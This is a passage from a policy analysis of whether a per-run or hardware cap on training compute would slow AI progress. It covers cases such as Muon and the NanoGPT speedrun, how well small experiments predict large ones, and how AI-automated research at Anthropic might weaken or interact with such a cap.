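It was even easier to show that FlashAttention worked. Ordinary attention makes a chip write a large table of intermediate results to memory and then read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fastest memory. It gives the same answer, so a speed test establishes most of its value. Barnett estimates that the team's hardware was about as fast as eight A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. Less than six months earlier, two Google researchers had used only 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to show that attention needs much less memory than people had assumed.

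Jianlin Su and colleagues developed rotary embeddings on hardware about as fast as a single H100. The MIT experiments described earlier detected the benefit in a model of just 3.6 million parameters, so almost any laboratory could have checked it.

Universities have done well at developing innovations that need little compute. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, but universities produced five of the nine that took a measurable amount of computation below 10²¹ FLOP.

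### Invented small and confirmed in large models

Google published a mixture-of-experts model for language in 2017, a few months before the transformer, and Noam Shazeer worked on both. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the mixture-of-experts model took 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train for English–German translation and 1.2 × 10²⁰ for English–French. It slightly outperformed Google's ordinary single model on both tasks and used slightly less compute.

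Yet researchers disagreed for years about whether the advantage would hold in large models. Later work that supported the design used much more compute. DeepSeek used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to develop its version with many small experts. The 2025 comparison with a dense model, described earlier, took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 300 times as much as Google's two translation models.

Once developers trusted the design, they could refine it with small runs. For example, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, used runs of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP to estimate that a model using one expert in 48 would reach the same loss with 1.69 times less compute than a model using one in eight (*Kimi K2*, 2025). It then built K2 with 384 experts, eight of them active for each token.

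Muon's history shows most clearly the steps from small invention to large model. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The standard optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats the parameters in a layer as a grid and evens out the change across it, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon optimizer* that models learn over 30% more efficiently from the same text, with less than 3% extra running time.

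Jordan's group worked on contests to train small models as fast as possible. In one, Muon trained an image-recognition model to the required accuracy in 2.6 seconds on a single A100. The largest result listed in a fuller version of the group's notes, *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), is a model that matched the biggest GPT-2 for $175 of compute. That pays for about 80 hours on an H100, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One collaborator, Yuchen Jin, supplied most of the chip time.

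The contests also tested, with little compute, whether Muon was better than AdamW. Researchers have published many optimisers that appeared to beat AdamW only because nobody had tuned AdamW properly. In a speed contest, anyone who could make AdamW work as well as Muon would have had an easy way to take the record. But Muon stayed in use through the next 12 records for training a small language model, which were set by seven people.

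This still left the question of larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that Muon's advantage shrank as they increased the size of the model and the amount of text. Some parameters kept growing until the number format could no longer represent them precisely. The researchers, most of them at Moonshot, fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step. They took the technique from AdamW, which a German university group had developed with less than 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. (The Su in the Moonshot team is Jianlin Su, the inventor of rotary embeddings.)

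The team demonstrated the fix in an 800-million-parameter model, using about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per run. For a more realistic comparison, they trained two mixture-of-experts models on 1.2 trillion tokens, one with each optimiser, using about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP apiece. The Muon model scored 37% on a programming test, compared with 29% for the other model, and the two did about equally well on a broad test of knowledge. The team then continued training the Muon model to 5.7 trillion tokens, for a total of about 8 × 10²² FLOP, more than 600 times the compute used in the $175 run.

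Some researchers still doubted that Muon would be practical on the largest clusters. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025) estimated that using Muon with existing software would add 278 days to a training run like the one for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, because chips would repeat one another's calculations. Muon's developers had estimated an extra 0.5%. Nobody could have settled the disagreement with one server, because it was about how well software could divide the calculation among thousands of chips.

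Three months later, Moonshot released K2, a trillion-parameter model it had trained with a modified version of Muon, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, two other leading Chinese models, also used Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

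Moonshot trained K2 as a product and based its claim that Muon beats AdamW on earlier, smaller experiments, so not all of K2's compute should be counted as compute used to prove Muon. The earlier experiments used roughly 10²³ FLOP in total. A per-run cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft, would have allowed all of them.

### Discoveries that came from large runs

The clearest candidate for a discovery that needed large runs is the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against training text. DeepMind inferred the rule from many smaller runs, then confirmed it by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That run alone took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so Barnett's figure of 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP can't include it. A team with better-designed small experiments might have corrected the earlier advice sooner, so the claim that the discovery needed large runs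 is a judgement about what was likely.

QK-Clip is a more recent case. Before training K2, Moonshot tested Muon in a model with 9 billion active parameters and 53 billion in total. The attention scores, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, soon passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. QK-Clip shrinks the parameters responsible whenever a score goes above a limit, which Moonshot set at 100. With QK-Clip, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. The scores were at the limit early on and settled to a normal range after about 30% of the run.

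Moonshot would have had little reason to invent QK-Clip without a training run large enough to become unstable, but a developer barred by a cap from such runs would have had little need for it. As noted earlier, the same is largely true of the Chinchilla rule. Losing such discoveries would do little to slow progress below the cap.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be an exception, because it could make models under a cap much more capable. Its history is also the hardest to reconstruct. OpenAI has not published the compute behind o1, which it released in September 2024. DeepSeek described its method when it released R1 four months later. Most of R1's compute went into pre-training the model it started from. DeepSeek's compute use is also a poor guide to how much the original discovery required, because OpenAI had already shown that the approach could work.

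OpenAI probably needed a strong model to start with, but the experiments themselves may have taken fairly little compute. A treaty signed now would not remove the strong open models that people have already downloaded, so researchers could keep experimenting on those even if the cap prevented anyone from training a new one of the same size.

### Small experiments inside rich laboratories

The transformer was trained on a small machine with eight P100s, but it came from a large organisation. Google employed most of the eight inventors, and two of them spent "countless long days", according to the paper, on new software for the project. Google had also trained the translation system that the transformer had to beat. The published experiments do not include whatever the team tried and abandoned.

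Still, the team would have had to run an enormous number of failed experiments for this to count as large-scale research. One 12-hour run of the smaller model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Testing 300 variants of that size would have taken 10²¹ FLOP, or five months on the original machine. A server with eight H100s could do the same work in under four days.

Google later used far more compute to search for better transformers. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimates that one automated search was equivalent to 274,120 hours on eight P100s, over 3,000 times as long as the larger version of the original transformer took to train. This is probably much too high, because it assumes that every step of the search took as long as a step for a full-sized model, and such searches usually use smaller models. But even a twentieth of the estimate would be 160 times the original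 run. The search still produced a less important invention than the original transformer, and the resulting design does not appear among the methods Barnett found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The typical small experiment has grown since then. One of the runs that Moonshot used to choose K2's number of experts could take up to 25 times as much compute as the whole transformer paper. Such a run was small only compared with K2 itself, which took 3,000 times more. One server could finish it in about four days, but a series of 50 would occupy the server for half a year. A research-compute cap could therefore slow this work considerably even if it allowed every individual run.

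Training large models also reveals problems that researchers can then study in small ones. When Liu and colleagues trained larger models with Muon, they noticed that its updates were too large for some parts of a model and too small for others. They then studied the problem in models of 800 million parameters, stopping each run after 4 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Those experiments took little enough compute for anyone to run, but someone who had only trained small models might not have thought to run them.

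A strict cap would have left the transformer's experiments possible, but it might have removed Google's reason to employ the people who ran them, since better translation is worth most to a company that can offer it to millions of users. Muon is stronger evidence that research can continue with little compute, because its inventors had no large laboratory supporting them. However, the laboratory that made it work in a leading model had a great deal of compute.

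### What the published record leaves out

Eight cases can't show what share of progress comes from ideas that took little compute to develop, because they include only what inventors chose to publish. Google's researchers disclosed their hardware and training times in 2017, but OpenAI disclosed neither for o1, which may be the most important case in the table. Recent accounts of how efficiency gains were made therefore come mostly from universities, online groups and companies that release their models.

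The published record may also credit the wrong people. A company that had found something like Muon in 2023 would have had a good commercial reason to keep it secret, and Jordan's group would still appear to be the inventors. If closed laboratories often find methods first, the record could overstate the importance of small groups. But small groups may find most of the good ideas, and closed laboratories may adopt them without saying so. Outsiders have little evidence to determine which is more common.

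A list of successes also leaves out the compute spent on failed attempts. Suppose 100 groups each use 10²⁰ FLOP to test a new optimiser, and only one optimiser proves useful. The successful group would report using 10²⁰ FLOP, but the field would have used 10²². Muon had unsuccessful predecessors. Researchers had tried similar optimisers since 2015, and a 2022 version lost to a well-tuned standard method. A cap on each developer separately would allow all 100 groups to continue, but a cap on the world's total research compute might not.

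Barnett's catalogue lists only methods that developers of large models adopted, so it leaves out low-compute inventions that nobody tested at scale or that help only small models. Some of these might be worth using under a cap.

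## Whether gains found in small experiments hold in large models

Researchers could still run small experiments under a cap, but a method that works in a small model doesn't always work in a larger one. Developers already face this problem because training a leading model twice to compare two methods would cost too much. Instead, they test methods in small models and try to predict the results in large ones.

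### How developers predict large runs

The simplest approach is to compare the options at one small size and assume that the winner will also win at a large size. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this for the choice of training text in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and scored the largest models on ten multiple-choice tests. By comparing two collections at 150 million parameters, they correctly picked the better one at 1 billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each 150-million-parameter run takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than ten hours on a single H100.

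Developers can also train models of several sizes, fit a scaling law to the results and extend the curve. *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives the example of using models of 190 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 13 billion. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method. None picked winners more accurately than a single-size comparison that used the same compute, even though the method uses the trend as well as the ranking.

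*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that small models also do little better than chance on many tests, so their scores are mostly noise. One solution is to measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, even when it picks a wrong one. With such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better collection of training data more than 80% of the time on several tests of knowledge and programming, using 0.01% of the large model's compute.

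Experiments can be smaller still if researchers tune them carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models of up to 268 million. The results depended mainly on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each update). When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate.

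Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well in them. About 8% of combinations of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A good method can therefore look bad in a small model because nobody found the right settings. But a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so a server with eight GPUs could test 256 combinations in at most 32 hours.

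The exact loss of a large model is harder to predict. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters predicted the loss of models up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. An error of that size matters because loss falls very slowly as compute rises. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By the same reasoning, an 8% error could correspond to nearly a fivefold difference in compute. Comparisons between two methods are less affected, because much of the error may be the same for both.

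### Why a ranking can reverse

A method that is ahead in small models falls behind in large ones if its loss declines more slowly as compute grows. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), this is why some text datasets look better than others at 150 million parameters but worse at a billion.

The difference between the two rates can be tiny. Suppose that method A starts with a removable loss 2% lower than method B's. A's loss then falls in proportion to 1/C^0.050 and B's in proportion to 1/C^0.052, where C is compute. B catches up when

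0.98 × C^0.002 = 1

with C measured relative to the compute of the first experiment. The solution is about 24,000, so A would win every comparison until the runs were 24,000 times larger. Few researchers could measure an exponent precisely enough in small models to see this coming.

Some apparent reversals come from the way researchers run the experiments. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, found that rankings of training text based on small models were only modestly similar to those based on large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75 (1 would mean an identical order). The rankings matched more closely when researchers trained the small models with much lower learning rates than usual.

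Scaling laws may also become less accurate at the largest sizes. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, say that loss in very large models falls more slowly than the usual law predicts. They suggest that only one component of the loss follows a power law, and that it makes up most of the loss in small models but less of it in large ones. If so, a cap would keep developers at model sizes where small experiments are most reliable.

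### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of small-scale progress is the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced the Muon optimiser. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a machine with eight H100s. Whoever reaches a loss of 3.28 fastest holds the record. Everyone uses the same training dataset, so contestants have to improve the model's design, the training method or the software.

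In May 2024, the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, started from a time of 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had cut this to about 3 minutes by January 2025. The time had fallen to 86 seconds by March 2026, and in June 2026 Wang (2026) reported an AI-assisted result of 77.34 seconds. An 86-second run takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

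In April 2026 METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set from May 2024 to March 2026. Together the records made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and the contestants' own inventions only 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions, which implies roughly 20 in total.

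Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of those four ideas as deep, though one agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. Four cases are too few to show whether agents have worse ideas than people, especially since nobody disclosed how many attempts failed before these four.

Borrowing existing methods can greatly inflate a rate of progress. The record time improved 31-fold in 22 months, or about 6.5× a year, but most of that gain came from catching up with methods the field already had. From January 2025 to March 2026, when contestants were inventing more, the time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a gain of about 1.9× a year.

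Progress at this scale also takes little labour. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers imply about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At that rate, a 1.9-fold gain would take one person around 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. METR warns that the estimate is very uncertain.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, uses the contest to estimate long-run progress at 1.6× a year. The contest's first program was modelled on GPT-2, so Gundlach treats the total gain of about 30-fold as seven years of progress, from 2019 to 2026. Better text, and better use of it, would multiply that gain by roughly 10 and raise the rate to 2.2× a year. To offset this progress, a cap would have to fall by about 38% a year at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one.

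These rates are relevant to a cap counted in FLOP because Gundlach found that nearly all the time saved in the contest came from doing less computation, with faster software accounting for a factor of only about 1.1. According to METR, Parker Whitfill gets a similar annual rate from the same contest.

Gundlach also notes that the contest's average rate of 1.6× a year matches the rate from the MIT experiments for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The match depends partly on the period chosen. Gundlach spreads the 155-fold gain in those experiments over 2012 to 2023, whereas Forethought spread it over 2017 to 2025 and got 1.9× a year. The estimates for 2019 to 2023 also differ, with the MIT experiments predicting a total gain of 2.85-fold and the contest's average rate implying 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's tricks don't work in larger models, and that the experiments missed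 some innovations.

### Whether the speedrun's methods transfer

The contest's methods seem to work in somewhat larger models. Gundlach reports that they speed up training by a similar factor at 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly less than at 124 million. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many recent improvements to nanochat, the low-cost GPT-2 replacement, came from the speedrun. Developers have also used Muon in trillion-parameter models.

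But Muon may be exceptional. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its innovations are unlikely to scale. Prime Intellect, an AI company that had 18 models compete on a version of the task, also lacks "strong conviction" that the resulting methods would help in real training. Contestants have spent two years optimising for one model size, one text collection and one target, so some of their gains probably come from settings that suit only that combination. Gundlach calls these effects scale-specific. They don't grow or shrink steadily with compute, and they may not help at other sizes.

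The contest can also lead people to reject methods that would help in longer runs. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students tried dozens of ideas to take 0.6 seconds off the record. Several optimisers failed because they build up information over more than 1,500 steps, and the whole run lasted only about 1,500. Training on short passages first made each step faster, but the software had to repeat its setup each time the length changed, which took more time than the faster steps saved. In a training run lasting weeks, that delay would hardly matter.

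### Optimisers in larger models

Controlled comparisons of optimisers show more clearly how gains change with model size. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately and calculated how much more text AdamW needed to reach the same loss as each alternative.

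The results show how much a poorly tuned baseline can inflate a reported speedup. Several papers had reported speedups of 2×, but Wen and colleagues made a 100-million-parameter model train nearly twice as fast just by tuning AdamW's learning rate in a widely used recipe. No alternative optimizer achieved a speedup of more than 1.4× over well-tuned AdamW.

The remaining advantage shrank as models grew. The best optimisers, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models and about 1.3 times as fast in medium-sized ones, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, they no longer improved average scores on other tests. Extending the trend, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

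Qiu and colleagues dispute that the optimisers themselves cause the decline. They tuned Muon and two similar optimisers thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then used rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger models. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size, close to Wen's result.

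This explanation is plausible, because Muon's settings may have been further from ideal than AdamW's. Wen and colleagues also adjusted some settings as models grew, but at 1.2 billion parameters they ran a full search to check the predicted settings only for AdamW. The larger tests of Muon described earlier, at up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, are also evidence against the prediction that it would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, a run of about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Muon's advantage therefore probably holds in larger models, though it is closer to 1.4× than to 2×.

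The dispute also shows that researchers can study scaling itself on small machines. Each of Qiu's largest runs took about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could complete in 20 hours.

### Filtering training text

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested whether this filtering still helps when compute is plentiful (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026). They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going through the same text many times.

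A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions of the web text than on the unfiltered text, with no sign that more training would ever change this. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version, once they had trained for long enough. A developer with little compute can train on only a small part of the web, so it gains by choosing the best part. A developer with much more compute runs out of good text, and even poor pages then add something new. Large models also seem able to learn from poor text without getting worse at other things. They even benefited from additional web pages whose words had been shuffled.

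Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, using one of the filters. From the trend, they estimate that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, around 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training runs. The estimate is uncertain because the archive is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample they tested. They also left out several common practices, such as adding text written by AI.

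### Gains that matter only under a cap

Companies that build the largest models want methods that work at 10²⁶ FLOP or more. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, a method that worked at that scale could be valuable to developers even if it failed at 10²⁶.

Suppose a method cuts the compute needed threefold at 10²⁴ FLOP but gives no benefit at 10²⁶. Leading companies would abandon it, and a study of their models would show no progress from it. But a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could use it to build a system that had previously required 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so regulators would have to cut the cap to a third to offset the gain. Estimates based on the largest models can therefore understate progress under a cap, even though gains that grow with scale can make the historical rate overstate it.

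Filtering is one gain that would survive under a cap. Even if Mohri's estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP were 10,000 times too high, filtering would still help at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer might benefit from filtering more strictly as the cap fell.

However, a small-scale gain would weaken a cap only if it lasted in runs as large as the cap allows. If Wen's prediction for Muon were right, its advantage would be gone by about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it would not help in a run just below 10²⁴ FLOP. Tricks that work only at 124 million parameters would not help there either. They would matter only under a far lower cap, or if a dangerous system could run on a model that small.

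A cap would narrow the gap in compute between small experiments and the largest training runs. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP uses a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run, but only a hundred-thousandth of that of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The ranking of methods A and B in the example would still hold after a thousandfold increase in compute but not after a hundred-thousandfold one. Researchers would therefore choose the wrong method less often under the cap than they do today.

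Under a per-run cap alone, large companies might not need to predict from small experiments whether a gain will hold in a large model. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so it could test promising methods at full size. A research-compute cap or a strict hardware cap would prevent this, and developers would again have to rely on small runs.

Developers could also revisit methods that worked in medium-sized models but failed in the largest ones. Leading companies have probably tried many such methods, but nobody outside those companies knows how many would help in models just below a cap. If many would, the compute needed for a dangerous system could fall unusually fast in the first year or two of a treaty.

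## Whether AI researchers could make up for missing compute

Most estimates of a cap's effects assume that humans do the research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company now delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If such systems can propose, code and analyse experiments, a cap that limited the number of experiments might slow research less, because a faster workforce would learn more from each one. But AI systems also need chips to run, so some caps would restrict this workforce as well as the experiments.

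### What automated researchers need

A per-run cap would hold back only the training of more capable models. Developers could keep using existing models for research, run more copies of them on chips no longer used to train giant models, and improve them with smaller amounts of further training.

Under a strict hardware cap, a chip running a research agent is unavailable for experiments. With human researchers, a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow progress about 2.8-fold on Greenblatt's exponents (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute), since the staff would keep working at full speed. If AI systems did all the research, a tenfold cut in chips could also reduce labour tenfold, and the same formula gives a tenfold slowdown. The true slowdown would probably be smaller, because losing nine of every ten copies of an agent slows research less than making every copy ten times slower. Better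 methods also reduce the compute each agent needs.

Automating AI research could therefore weaken a cap on compute per training run while making research more sensitive to a cap on hardware. The size of both effects depends on how much AI has already sped up research and how much of that speedup came from having more compute.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models.

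METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not be a surprise.

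When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI separately found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A fourth, on which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed none, though it had too little early data to rule out a change.

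METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation for the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. The missing pages might show whether Anthropic's researchers needed little compute or simply had plenty, which anyone designing a cap would want to know. METR's team had not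 expected to find much acceleration, which counts in its favour. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Overall progress combines better methods with larger training runs. If training compute grew no faster than before, methods must have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in this, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
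2. Researchers need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now is larger still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calls the last figure very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers.

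The first step matters most for a treaty, because a cap has to offset progress in methods. If methods had been improving 3× a year and the pace rose 2.5-fold, they would now improve nearly 16× a year (3^2.5). To offset that, a cap would have to fall by about 94% a year instead of 67%. But Anthropic reached its present pace without a cap, and Cotra's second step assumes that the company's experiment compute grew no faster than before.

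### How much of the acceleration came from compute

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that this assumption is probably wrong. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out a large increase in the compute Anthropic used for experiments.

Tadepalli starts from Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and experiment compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. But the researchers now have twice as many ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more to their company. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, its best choice is to double its experiment compute too. That speeds up progress by another factor of about 1.37 (2^0.45), making it twice as fast overall.

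On a logarithmic scale, AI assistance accounts for 55% of this doubling and the additional compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies the same split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which gives 44% for AI assistance and 36% for research compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

The result depends on chips being available at a constant price. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli considers this assumption the weak point. A company has to buy the additional chips or take them from training and from customers, and either may become more expensive as it adds more. A company facing rising costs would add less compute, so AI assistance would deserve a larger share of the credit. But AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time the company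 doubled its research compute. If labour and compute replace each other less easily than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even if that cost quadruples with each doubling.

Anthropic may not have had time to move its chips, but for AI to deserve 80% of the credit, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because Anthropic's leaders presumably discuss compute every month. A much larger exponent for labour would also account for METR's figure, but companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, which suggests that labour's exponent is, if anything, below 0.55.

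This is an argument from incentives, and a count of the chips that Anthropic used for experiments would be better evidence. Comments from Anthropic's staff fit the argument. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another, previously held up by writing code, was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR's finding of no bottleneck is also compatible with the argument, because a company that can keep adding experiment compute won't run short of it.

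Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the added compute because Anthropic had little use for that compute until AI arrived. This is a reasonable account of the past, but a regulator needs to know what would have happened if AI had improved and research compute had not grown. In the example above, progress would have become 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast, so a cap that froze research compute would have prevented a little over half of the increase. If the added compute did contribute to the speedup, Cotra's tenfold estimate would also be too high, because Anthropic would have needed less additional labour to reach its present pace.

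### How far labour could go without more compute

Even if research compute were frozen, a larger AI workforce could still speed up progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that such a workforce might make a great deal of progress before a shortage of compute stopped it. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI-driven research could raise efficiency 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. If that happened under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could stay within the cap and build models that would previously have taken 10²⁹ FLOP.

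The best reply to Davidson, which he quotes, is Epoch AI's argument that a shortage of compute will eventually stop the acceleration if labour and experiments are complements. Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, but gives the example of American manufacturing, where economists have put it at about 0.7 for labour and capital. Epoch AI writes that at that value the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates that at the same value even unlimited labour could make progress only about 6 times as fast with today's compute, and the pace would fall again as ideas became harder to find.

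Davidson doubts that estimates from factories are a good guide. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of adding more workers, whereas AI systems could become smarter and faster. In estimates over longer periods, labour can generally replace more capital, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise, which a laboratory run by fast AI systems might do in weeks.

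Davidson also argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. When a method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic could respond that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful, and that more efficient methods don't let laboratories run more of those. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, but progress did not slow.

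That is good evidence against a hard limit, but it doesn't show that large experiments are unimportant. Research labour grew quickly in the same years, which may have hidden some of the damage. If the MIT experiments on scale-dependent methods are right, larger training runs also raised the measured rate of progress.

Finally, Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up of less than 10 times is implausible, because abundant labour could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and improve every piece of software. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers. His preferred range for the elasticity is about 0.83 to 1. In that range, compute makes little difference until research labour has grown at least a thousandfold, but a large difference by the time it has grown 100,000-fold.

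Davidson asked what happens when compute stays fixed. A cap that reduced compute would lower the ceiling in proportion, so his argument is less reassuring for developers facing a deep cut. The table below applies his formula, with equal weights for labour and compute, to a developer that loses 90% of its experiment compute. A value of 1 is the pace before the cut, with the original amount of labour.

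| Research labour | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.83 | Elasticity of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 10 times as much | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 100 times as much | 3.2 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 3.2 | 0.57 |

At the top of Davidson's range for the elasticity, ten times as much labour would fully make up for the lost compute. At the bottom, it would take nearly a hundred times as much. If the elasticity were slightly below that range, close to the manufacturing estimate, no amount of labour would restore even 60% of the old pace.

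Nobody can yet say which column is right. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI companies ranged from near zero to 2.58, a wider range than the table covers. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't show which is right either, because labour and experiment compute probably rose together. The table also assumes that the additional labour is available. If the cap covered the chips that run AI systems, a developer might not have enough of them for a hundredfold increase in labour.

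### Research that needs few experiments

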